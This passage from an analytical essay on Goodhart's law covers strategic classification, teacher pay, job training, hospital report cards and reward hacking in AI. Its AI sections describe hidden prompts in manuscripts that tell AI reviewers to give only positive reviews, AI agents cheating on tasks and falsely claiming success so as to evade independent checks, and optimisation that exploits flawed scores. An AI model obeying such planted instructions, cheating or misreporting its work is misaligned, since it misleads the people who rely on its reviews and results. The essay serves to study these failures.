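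The linear model can produce this result if the abilities that help students prepare for a test also help them at college. Suppose college success equals quality plus half of gaming ability. The score then accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in success at b = 0, all of it at b = 0.5, 90 per cent at b = 1 and 64 per cent at b = 2. The score therefore predicts success better at moderate stakes than at b = 0, but worse when stakes are very high. Some of the preparation may also have been real learning, which would count as improvement rather than gaming. The Brazilian result suggests to me that effort aimed at a test may give an evaluator useful information.

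### What stricter thresholds cost honest applicants

Many scores are used to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a school place. Computer scientists study the gaming of such scores under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to predict success, but once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

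Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a decision rule, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can then pay to change the data. The Jury wants to classify the original data correctly. The Contestant pays for a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. If each state of the data has its own price, as owning a given number of books does, the Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

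The usual remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose the number of books families own is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and children from homes with at least 50 are qualified. Suppose also that any family will buy up to 20 books to get a place.

| Books required | Correct decisions | Average books a qualified family must buy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0 |
| 60 | 90% | 1 |
| 70 | 100% | 4 |
| 80 | 90% | 9 |

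If the threshold is 50 books, families with 30 to 49 buy enough to get in. If it is 70, the school admits only qualified families, because only those that started with at least 50 can reach it. But every qualified family with fewer than 70 books then has to buy more, which teaches the children nothing extra, and a family that owns 60 and refuses to buy more loses its place.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. They define the social burden as the average cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted. If people game the score and an institution makes its decisions more accurate than they would be under the ordinary threshold, this burden always rises. Their real-life example is credit scoring, where creditworthy Americans open credit lines just to improve their scores.

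The burden can also be unequal. If a book is twice as hard for a poor family to afford, that family will buy at most 10. At a threshold of 60, the average burden on qualified families is 1 unit for the rich and 2 for the poor. At a threshold of 70, these averages rise to 4 and 8, and the school rejects the fifth of qualified poor children whose families own 50 to 59 books. In Milli and colleagues' model, the gap between groups also widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

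A random rule, of the kind Braverman and Garg study in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), can sometimes avoid much of this cost. Suppose the school accepts nobody with 40 books or fewer and everybody with 60 or more, and between those numbers the chance of a place rises by 5 percentage points per book. A place is worth 20 books to a family, so each 5-point increase is worth one book, and buying more books brings no net gain. If families then buy none, 95 per cent of decisions are correct. The rule is then more accurate than a threshold of 60 and costs less, although the school turns away 5 per cent of qualified children by chance and would have to defend doing so.

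### Three cases from AI

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the rating they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a model and got different ratings, so part of the gain from choosing the best result is luck.

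If 27 variants were identical and their ratings differed only by random error, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors above the true one. Publishing it would overstate the model's quality without changing it. If the variants really differ, picking the winner also selects for quality. When real differences and random errors have equal variance, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Private testing can therefore both improve the published model and falsify its rating, and the rating doesn't show how much of each occurred. Developers who can afford to test more variants can also game the rating more.

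Researchers have also tried to falsify peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes 18 manuscripts containing concealed instructions to AI reviewers, some in white text on a white page. Typically, the instruction was to give a positive review only. A language model processing the file might follow instructions that a human reader wouldn't notice.

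The instructions in the manuscripts were meant to change the reviewer's verdict, and the research stayed the same. One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who break the rules by using AI. That defence is more plausible for an instruction that exposes the use of a model than for an instruction to give praise. The manuscripts are evidence of attempts, which fail if a person writes the review or the model ignores the instruction. If an attempt succeeds, a journal may accept a weaker paper over a better one, so the journal's quality can fall even though no paper got worse.

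The third case is harder to classify. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon, depending on how it counted cheating, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended.

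Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two methods.

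Cheating falsifies the task result, but it lowers quality only if the model would have succeeded honestly, because the user then loses a finished task. If an honest attempt would have failed, the user gets no usable work either way. Counting every cheated attempt as a failure fairly reflects what the user received, but it may understate what the model can do.

### Keeping the scoring rule secret

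Agents may find it harder to game a rule they don't know. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that Google became more secretive about its search algorithm after some retailers manipulated its results, even though many retailers had asked for more openness. In the paper's model, an agent does two tasks, and only the agent knows which one it finds easier. The evaluator keeps the agent uncertain about how much each task will count.

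Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks and will earn 30 dollars for each hour spent on one of them, chosen by coin toss after the work is done. Ten hours on one task bring either 300 dollars or nothing, while five hours on each bring 150 dollars for certain, so a worker who dislikes risk will divide the time fairly evenly. If the worker knew in advance that both tasks paid 15 dollars an hour, even a slight preference would lead to ten hours on the easier one. Under the coin toss, a worker who leans towards the easier task bears some risk, and the employer has to pay the worker for bearing it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that opaque schemes, which hide how each task will be rewarded, can still beat the best transparent ones, particularly when the employer needs both tasks done and the worker's preference between them is weak.

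The same logic applies to falsification if each score takes separate effort to falsify, but not if one trick raises every score that might count. It also requires an agent who dislikes risk, whereas standard reinforcement learning generally trains a model to maximise its average reward. For such a model, a coin toss between two scores is equivalent to a known average of the two, so the randomness gives no extra protection. Training also gradually reveals the rule through the rewards.

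Hardt and colleagues share Kleinberg and Raghavan's doubt that a rule will stay secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), applicants estimate an unpublished rule from data they can observe. Secrecy can then make the decisions worse. If the school requires 70 books but keeps the number secret, and every family guesses 60, qualified families with 50 to 69 books buy too few or none. The school rejects all of them, and the share of correct decisions falls from 100 to 80 per cent. A threshold that allows for gaming works only if qualified people know how much gaming they need to do to meet it.

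### Checking claims independently

An evaluator can also try to detect false claims directly. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, preprint, November 2026) considers AI agents that report their own success and collect a bonus for it. Each claim goes through several checks, any of which can expose it if it is false. If the checks are independent and catch a false claim with probabilities s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the claim escapes all of them with probability (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ). Su concludes that this product is an upper limit on the share of claims that can be profitably false. With three independent checks that each catch half of false claims, the limit is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent.

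The limit is a share of all claims made, and false claims can make up a much larger share of accepted claims. If an agent makes 100 claims and 80 are false, the evaluator accepts about 10 of the false ones along with the 20 true ones, so about a third of the claims it pays for are false. To prevent this, the evaluator has to deter false claims as well as catch them. An agent that cares only about its average payoff gains from lying if 12.5 per cent of the bonus is worth more than 87.5 per cent of the penalty, so a penalty above one seventh of the bonus is enough to deter it.

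These figures depend heavily on the checks being independent. If all three catch the same half of false claims, the second and third add nothing, and the penalty has to be as large as the bonus. In an intermediate case, the checks might all give the same result on 40 per cent of false claims and act independently on the rest. The escape rate is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 12.5, or 27.5 per cent, more than twice the limit. Three LLM judges built on the same model could easily miss the same false claims, for example by all trusting a confident summary of work that nobody did.

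Agents can also cause the correlation themselves. When the checks fail independently across ordinary false claims, one false claim in eight still gets past all three. An agent that learns to recognise those claims can limit its false claims to that kind, and all of them will get through. Su accepts that independence fails if the agent can influence which check it faces, and recommends assigning audits at random. Random assignment helps when some checks would catch the claim, but not when they all miss it.

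Su's experiments don't really test the limit. In a simulation, replacing a review based on several metrics with a single-metric one raised the gaming rate only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent. But the simulated audit had only one chance to detect each false claim, and the review's other metrics included speed and cost, which can't show that a claimed success is false. In a separate experiment of 240 runs with two real language models, false claims of success occurred in at most 1.7 per cent of runs in any condition. The tasks were short and had definite answers, so there was little gaming for extra checks to catch.

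## What happened to quality in schools, hospitals and job training

A study can test the strong form of Goodhart's law only if it measures quality separately from the score agents are paid for. Many field studies don't, so they show that agents changed their behaviour to suit a score, but not whether pupils learned less or patients got worse care. An American study of job training and two randomised trials of teacher pay did measure quality separately, and their results differ.

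### Job-training agencies that timed their reports

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) set up an American federal programme that trained disadvantaged people through local agencies. Agencies that met certain standards typically received extra money. The most important measure was the employment rate at termination, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency officially closed their files. The programme's aim, however, was to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without training.

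Agencies had some choice over that day because they could close a file at any time in the 90 days after training ended. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) asked whether agencies used this choice to win awards, and whether doing so took staff time away from training or only changed the accounts. They say more about this work in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book about incentives in American job training.

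An agency that wants the highest possible employment rate immediately closes the file of any trainee who has a job, and keeps every other file open until the trainee finds work or the 90 days run out. Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent. If a trainee found a job on day 40 and lost it on day 60, the agency could count that as a success, although it had only waited to close the file.

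What agencies did at the end of the award year is clearer evidence that they were responding to the awards. Suppose the standard is 60 per cent and, on the last day of the year, an agency has closed 100 files and has 20 unemployed trainees with files still open. Whether it benefits from closing those 20 files that day depends on how many of the first 100 trainees had jobs.

| Employed among the 100 | Unemployed trainees reported now | Final rate | Award |
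|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% | Yes |
| 66 | 10 | 60% | Yes |
| 55 | 20 | 45.8% | No |

With 75 employed, the agency can report all 20 and still meet the standard. With 66, it can report only 10 without falling below it, so it holds the other 10 over to the next year. With 55, it has already missed the standard, so it reports all 20 and starts the next year without them.

Real agencies followed much the same pattern. They waited longer to close the files of unemployed trainees than those of employed ones, but waited less if the training had ended in the last three months of the year. In those months, agencies doing very well or very badly against the standard closed the files of unemployed trainees soonest. A weak local job market might explain some of the waiting, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the best and worst agencies closed these files sooner than those in the middle.

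Courty and Marschke used data from the National JTPA Study, part of a randomised evaluation of the programme, to measure how much training raised earnings. It raised them less in agencies that moved dates around more, which suggests that the practice went beyond falsification and lowered the quality of training. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, at the end of the award year, and people who received training in June gained less from it. Courty and Marschke conclude that staff spent time on the year-end figures that they would otherwise have spent on training.

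The comparison between agencies is the weaker evidence, since a badly run agency might both train people poorly and rely on reporting tricks. The June result partly avoids that problem, although people who train in June may differ from those who train in other months. The chapter gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Because the awards applied across the programme, the study can show that gaming lowered quality, but not that the awards lowered it overall. They might also have made staff work harder during the rest of the year, though the evidence for such a benefit is poor. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) reviewed the research and found that performance systems had mostly failed to push agencies to increase the average effect of training, but had induced strategic behaviour.

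In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke also propose a field test of the weak form of the law. They estimate the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after rewards are tied to the measure. If the correlation falls, they infer gaming. Data from a public-sector organisation were consistent with such a fall. Researchers can use the test without catching anyone gaming, but they need a measure of the true goal from both periods, which few organisations collect.

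### Choosing trainees who would have found work anyway

An agency can also raise its employment rate by choosing whom to train, which researchers call cream skimming. Suppose training would raise one applicant's chance of finding a job from 80 to 85 per cent and another's from 30 to 50 per cent. An agency with one place scores better by training the first applicant, but training would raise the second applicant's chance by four times as much.

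Cream skimming lowers quality only if the people who look best on paper gain less from training than the people they displace. In their chapter, Courty and Marschke warn that evidence of a preference for job-ready applicants doesn't prove this. If the first applicant's chance rose from 60 to 85 per cent instead, the score and the programme's aim would favour the same person. Another chapter of the book attributes differences in who took part in JTPA partly to cream skimming, but also to eligibility rules, applicants' own choices and how many people knew about the programme.

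Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-training contracts as they moved gradually from partly to fully performance-based pay. Because contracts changed at different times, they could compare the change in results where pay had switched with the change where it hadn't. They found cream skimming and other gaming, but neither had much effect on programme outcomes. For workers who were easier to employ, full performance pay appeared to increase job placements, which were the rewarded measure, but not how long the jobs lasted. The extra placements are a real benefit, though the evidence for them is mild.

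Bonuses had a similar result at Jobcentre Plus, a British public employment agency that rewarded teams for five targets, some easier to measure than others. Burgess and others found, according to Heckman and colleagues' book, that the bonuses affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the less precise measures of quality. Staff improved what was easiest to verify, as the multitask model predicts, but the finding doesn't show that they neglected the rest.

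### Two trials of teacher pay

In the late 1990s a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random from 100 that the government considered in need of help (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010). The prizes depended on a school's average mark in government exams, and included suits, tea sets and bed linen worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. The charity also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. These exams are the best measure of quality in the trial.

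*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 100 schools could earn individual bonuses based on their own pupils' gains in maths and language, teachers in another 100 shared a bonus based on their school's average gain, and the remaining 100 schools had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of a year's salary, similar to the Kenyan prizes. Pupils also took science and social studies tests that did not count towards the bonuses, and by the second year the schools knew this.

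The table gives the effects after two years, in standard deviations of the comparison schools' marks. A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Test | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, rewarded exams | +0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Kenya, separate exams | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.11 |
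| India, maths (rewarded) | +0.27 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| India, language (rewarded) | +0.17 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| India, science (unrewarded) | +0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| India, social studies (unrewarded) | +0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 |

In Kenya, teachers raised the score that won prizes by more than they raised results on the rewarded exams. To stop schools from pushing weak pupils out, the prize formula gave every absent pupil 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects. But a pupil could expect about 25 from guessing, so schools gained marks just by getting more pupils to sit the exams. The share of pupils who took them rose by 7 percentage points, though the dropout rate didn't change. Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the gain in the prize score to this rise in participation.

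Teachers also held more exam-preparation sessions, and their pupils did relatively better on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer. Exam technique probably explains part of that, since teachers in these sessions told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. But the teachers missed school as often as before, about one day in five. Their pupils' reports showed no increase in homework, although three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more because of the programme.

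The Kenyan evidence therefore fits falsification better than degradation, because the score rose while learning apparently did not change. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the gap between the effects on the rewarded and separate exams could be due to chance, and the range for the separate exams includes both a moderate loss and a moderate gain. Taking the rewarded exam may also have helped some pupils by giving them practice for the final exam that decides entry to secondary school.

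The Indian bonuses seem to have improved learning. The gains were about as large on new questions as on ones from earlier tests, so drilling old papers can't explain much of them. They were also similar on multiple-choice and other questions in most comparisons, and they appeared on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form. The bonuses raised maths and language marks by 0.22 standard deviations, while spending a similar amount on an extra teacher or on school materials raised them by 0.09.

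Muralidharan and Sundararaman also investigated why science and social studies improved without a reward. After adjusting for each pupil's improvement in maths and language, they found little or no further advantage for the bonus schools in the other subjects. This suggests that teachers taught those subjects as before, and that better reading raised pupils' marks in them, especially in social studies. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, an hour spent on the rewarded subject also raised marks in other subjects.

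### Why the Kenyan and Indian results differ

The two results may be closer than they look. If a standard deviation means the same thing in both trials, chance could explain the gap between the Kenyan separate exams and the Indian science tests, but probably not the gap between the Kenyan exams and the Indian social studies tests. The tests also differed in content, since the Kenyan exams covered the same subjects as the rewarded exams, mostly in another format, while the Indian tests covered other subjects. Glewwe and colleagues point out that general exam technique could have helped pupils in India with unfamiliar subjects too.

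The rules for winning money also differed. The Kenyan scheme was a contest that fewer than half the schools could win. In India, each percentage point of average improvement earned more money, above a minimum that applied in the first year. Kenyan teachers could win only as a school. In India, individual bonuses raised maths and language marks by 0.28 standard deviations over two years and school bonuses raised them by 0.15, so the shared prize can't be the whole explanation.

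I think how easy the scores were to game matters more. Kenyan teachers could easily raise scores by getting pupils to turn up and guess. The Indian trial also had a penalty for absent pupils, but attendance at the tests was no higher in bonus schools, so this didn't raise their scores. Outside teams gave the tests and marked them under supervision. Cheating was still possible, and the researchers removed two cases from the second-year results, but teaching may have been the easiest way for most teachers to earn the bonus.

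It is less clear how the Indian teachers raised scores. They were absent as often as teachers in the comparison schools, and classroom observers saw no difference between the two groups. In interviews, 64 per cent said they had made special preparations for the tests, compared with 32 per cent in the comparison schools, and they were more likely to mention practice tests and classes after hours. The Kenyan interviews about homework are a reason to be careful with such answers. In India, though, the pupils of teachers who reported extra classes or practice tests made larger gains, which gives the answers some support.

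Neither trial found the harm that critics of performance pay expect, but both took place where that harm was least likely. Teachers with a lot of unused working time can prepare pupils for a test without giving up other lessons. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a study that found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on a given day and fewer than half teaching. They also suggest that in a school system built around exams, good teaching may not differ much from teaching to the test.

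### American schools under pressure from tests

In 1996–97, Chicago introduced a policy that held back pupils with low marks and put their schools on probation. According to Heckman and colleagues' book, Brian Jacob found that maths and reading results rose sharply, but that teachers shifted away from science and social studies, which mattered less under the policy, and placed more pupils in special education. This is direct evidence that effort moved between subjects, but whether the children's education got worse depends on how much they lost in science and how much of the gain in maths and reading was real. Glewwe and colleagues note that the gains were largest in the skills that the high-stakes exam tested.

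A second test helps separate learning from preparation for one exam. Glewwe and colleagues cite Koretz's estimate that a reward programme for teachers in Kentucky raised marks on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had much smaller effects on another test. Most of the gain therefore didn't carry over, although pupils may still have learned something. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two other American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' results, even on the narrow measure.

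Teachers can also alter pupils' answers or otherwise help them cheat. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect this in test data by looking for unexpectedly large changes in a class's marks together with suspicious patterns in its answers, such as a string of questions that the whole class gets right. Either sign can occur by chance, and a good teacher can also produce a large rise in marks. But if the two signs occur together more often than chance would predict, that points to cheating.

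According to Glewwe and colleagues, Jacob and Levitt estimated that 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the tests began to carry high stakes. That share is too small to change the city's average much, but it can greatly affect who is rewarded when rewards go to the largest gains. If 45 classes in 1,000 cheated and all of them ranked among the 100 with the biggest gains, nearly half of those 100 would be there because of cheating.

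This kind of cheating is close to pure falsification, since changing an answer sheet takes little time from lessons. Figlio and Winicki, cited by Glewwe and colleagues, found that school districts in Virginia put more calories into school lunches on the days of high-stakes tests. The extra calories may have helped children concentrate for an afternoon, but their marks then reflected an unusually good day.

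### Hospitals that choose their patients

Report cards give the public information about how well hospitals perform. A hospital can improve its card by treating patients better or by avoiding those who are likely to do badly. Dranove and colleagues (2003), whose work is summarised in Heckman and colleagues' book, found that the cards led to substantial selection by providers, and that the patients they treated were less ill than before. They concluded that the cards reduced welfare overall.

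Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients, 90 low-risk and 10 high-risk. Surgery carries a 2 per cent risk of death for low-risk patients and 20 per cent for high-risk patients, but 40 per cent of the high-risk patients would die without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 3.8 patients die on average and the published death rate is 3.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the high-risk patients, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but average deaths among the original 100 patients rise to 5.8.

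This is the clearest form of degradation because the score improves when patients who needed treatment don't get it. A researcher who looks only at treated patients would see the death rate nearly halve, and would have to follow the patients the surgeon turned away to find the harm. Accurately adjusting the published rate for patients' risk would remove the incentive to turn away risky patients, but a surgeon can often see signs of risk that the data don't record.

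Selection could have helped the high-risk patients who were turned away, if they would have done better without surgery or in a more specialised hospital. Dranove and colleagues' judgement that welfare fell therefore matters more here than the finding that surgeons operated on healthier patients.

In the best-known criticism of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) described the response as "hitting the target and missing the point". Interviews by Goddard and colleagues also suggested that measuring performance in the service could produce a wide range of unintended responses. Neither source shows whether patients ended up worse off. In emergency departments, for example, a shorter wait is part of what patients want, but staff could meet a waiting-time target by working faster, recording times dishonestly or rushing other patients, and the recorded wait would look the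 same. A fair test would also need data on how patients fared after they left the department.

### How the cases fit the four outcomes

These cases cover three of the four outcomes, but the evidence for each is uneven.

| Case | Evidence on quality apart from the score | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher bonuses in India | Unrewarded subjects improved | Improvement |
| Teacher prizes in Kenya | No clear change in separate exams | Falsification |
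| Cheating by Chicago teachers | No separate measure of harm to teaching | Falsification |
| Timing of reports in US job training | Training raised earnings less where agencies gamed more | Degradation |
| Hospital report cards | Treated patients were healthier, and researchers judged that welfare fell | Degradation |

None of these cases involved distortion that lowered both quality and pay, as one would expect if agents soon give up tricks that cost them money. The closest is that of the job-training agencies that reported all their unemployed trainees in a bad year, but they lowered only a score that had already missed its standard, and doing so improved their chances for the following year.

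Published cases may also overrepresent falsification. Courty and Marschke explain that researchers often study misreporting and timing because the details of a contract can show that such behaviour serves only the score. It is much harder to prove that an agent put real effort into the wrong task. The distortions that are easiest to prove are therefore likely to do the least direct damage.

Even good data may not distinguish falsified scores from lower quality. Paul Oyer compared similar companies whose financial years ended in different months and found that sales varied more around the end of the financial year, when firms calculate salespeople's bonuses. The sales figures would look much the same whether salespeople only moved the dates on orders, which would falsify the score, or saved their effort for the last few weeks, which may have meant worse service for customers earlier in the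 year.

The teacher trials also lasted only two years, too short to show how pay for scores changes who becomes a teacher. Glewwe and colleagues expect little effect in Kenya, where qualified people already queue for teaching posts. In India, the teachers who said they favoured performance pay later got better results from their pupils. If a permanent scheme attracted more people like them, it could raise quality in a way neither trial could measure.

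## What happens to quality when a model is optimised against a score

An AI developer can optimise one model against a score as weakly or as strongly as it likes, whereas a school district can't try fifty different bonuses on the same teachers. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a request, a scoring program grades them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger selection. The model itself doesn't change, so any loss of quality comes from the selection.

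### Picking the best-scored of n answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a score that works until a developer relies on it too heavily. In the example, a model gives one of three answers to a request.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
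| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, on which C gets full marks. Across the model's ordinary output, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, so a developer who tested the score on a sample of answers would probably be satisfied.

Gans uses the example to discuss training. The extension to best-of-n is calculated from his numbers and isn't in his paper. C wins if it appears among the n answers, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if all n answers are B, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise A wins, so expected quality is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

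| n | Chance that A wins | Chance that C wins | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 72% | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | 0.623 | 0.824 |
| 19 | 68% | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality rises at first because selection replaces B with A. By n = 8, B has almost disappeared, and the only way left to raise the score is to replace A with C, which raises the score by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. From n = 19 onwards, users would be better off with a single unselected answer. Between n = 4 and n = 100, the average score rises by 4 per cent while average quality falls by 45 per cent, so a developer who watched only the score would see slow, steady progress.

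At large n, quality depends on which answer has the highest score, and the overall correlation is a poor guide to which answer that is. If C scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, quality would approach 0.9 as n grew, although the correlation would only rise from 0.88 to 0.91. Reading the winning answers is a better check, because at n = 100 about 17 of every 20 winners are C, whereas a random sample of 20 answers from the model would often contain no C at all.

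### Training on the same score

Reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives each answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give each answer with the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. Gans shows that such training would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller λ pushes the model harder towards high scores.

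With the same three answers, quality peaks at about 0.86 when λ is near 0.035. It drops below the untrained model's 0.743 when λ is less than about 0.008, and approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero.

Gans's formula also implies that, as λ shrinks, average quality rises as long as score and quality are positively correlated among the answers the model currently gives, and falls once that correlation is negative. At the start the model mostly gives A and B, which the score ranks correctly, but later it mostly gives A and C, which the score ranks in the wrong order. A correlation that the developer measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end. If the score ranks all the answers correctly, the correlation never turns negative and harder training never lowers average quality.

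Even when a score accurately measures what the developer wants, optimising against it can lower quality for some users, because users want different things. Suppose one answer rates 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, and another rates 0.5 and 0.9. A developer who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3 scores them at 0.72 and 0.62, so a model trained hard on this score gives only the first answer. A user with the opposite weights values the first answer at 0.48. The same user would have averaged 0.63 if the untrained model gave each answer half the time, and could have had 0.78 by choosing freely between the two.

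Gans concludes that where objectives vary, developers should often keep a broadly capable model and apply preferences afterwards, for example by best-of-n. That would help the user who prefers brevity, but it doesn't correct a flawed score. Best-of-n with Gans's own flawed score makes users worse off once n reaches 19.

### Why almost every score is hackable

Skalse and others say reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect score lowers expected performance on the true goal, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026). By this definition, a score is hackable if some change in the model's behaviour would raise the expected score and lower expected quality.

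Unhackable scores are very rare, because a language model samples its answers at random and training can adjust the probabilities in any direction. Suppose C scores only 0.40, so that the score now ranks A, B and C correctly. A model that always answers B has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. A model that answers A 38 per cent of the time and C 62 per cent of the time has a quality of 0.59 and a score of about 0.484. Moving from the first model to the second raises the score and lowers quality, despite the correct ranking.

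To rule this out, differences in score must be proportional to differences in quality. In the example, the score rises by 0.47 points per unit of quality between B and A (0.14 points for 0.3 units), but by 0.40 between C and B (0.08 points for 0.2 units). Whenever these rates differ, a model can mix answers in a way that raises the score and lowers quality. Apart from a score that is the same for every answer, the only unhackable score is quality on another scale. Skalse and others prove this in general for models that can randomise freely. If a model had to give one fixed answer, a score that ranked the answers correctly would be enough.

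Skalse and others call a score hackable if some change in the model's behaviour would raise the score and lower quality, even if training would never make that change. Under the corrected ranking, for example, both best-of-n and penalised training lead to A, the best answer, and neither would switch from B to a mixture of A and C. The definition counts an almost perfect score as hackable along with a terrible one, so predicting what training will do requires knowing more about the score's errors.

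### Rare, very large errors

Suppose for now, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results, that the score is quality plus an error unrelated to it. The error is light-tailed if large errors become rare very quickly, as with the normal bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does under a power law such as 1/x³.

For example, suppose quality and error both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer scores 10. A quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10, because two rather unusual values are far more probable than one extreme value. But if quality still follows the bell curve and the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with an error of 5, so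 a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a developer keeps only answers that score above a rising threshold, and errors in the score are independent of quality, the result depends on how those errors are distributed. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality returns to its level before selection. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, but users end up no worse off than with no selection.

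On the way back, score and quality are negatively correlated among the selected answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that a better answer needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, errors that exceed a smaller minimum typically do so by less. For example, if the threshold is 10 and errors follow the 1/x³ law, passing answers of quality 0 have an average score of 15, while those of quality 1 average 14.5.

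El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selection from this. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality before selection, and errors follow a power law, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This limit is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent at 0.99. To select the top 1 per cent safely, an evaluator would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select roughly one candidate in 50 billion before score and quality become only weakly correlated among those selected.

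A KL penalty offers little protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer that scores 1,000 about once in a million times. A model that gives this answer once in a hundred times has an average score about 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores a model can reach any average score while keeping this divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a model behaves almost exactly as the original did, so its quality hardly changes.

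They also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models trained to predict human preferences. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 answers from a chatbot, and searched for text with unusually high scores. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous. The search found nothing worth exploiting, since giving its best result 1 per cent of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is moderately good evidence about these two small models but weaker evidence about reward models in general, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

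Developers can also remove heavy tails by capping the score, but this causes problems when real outcomes have heavy tails. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. A cap is also not enough, because quality can still fall when scores are bounded, as in Gans's example, where they all lie between 0 and 1.

### Errors that depend on quality

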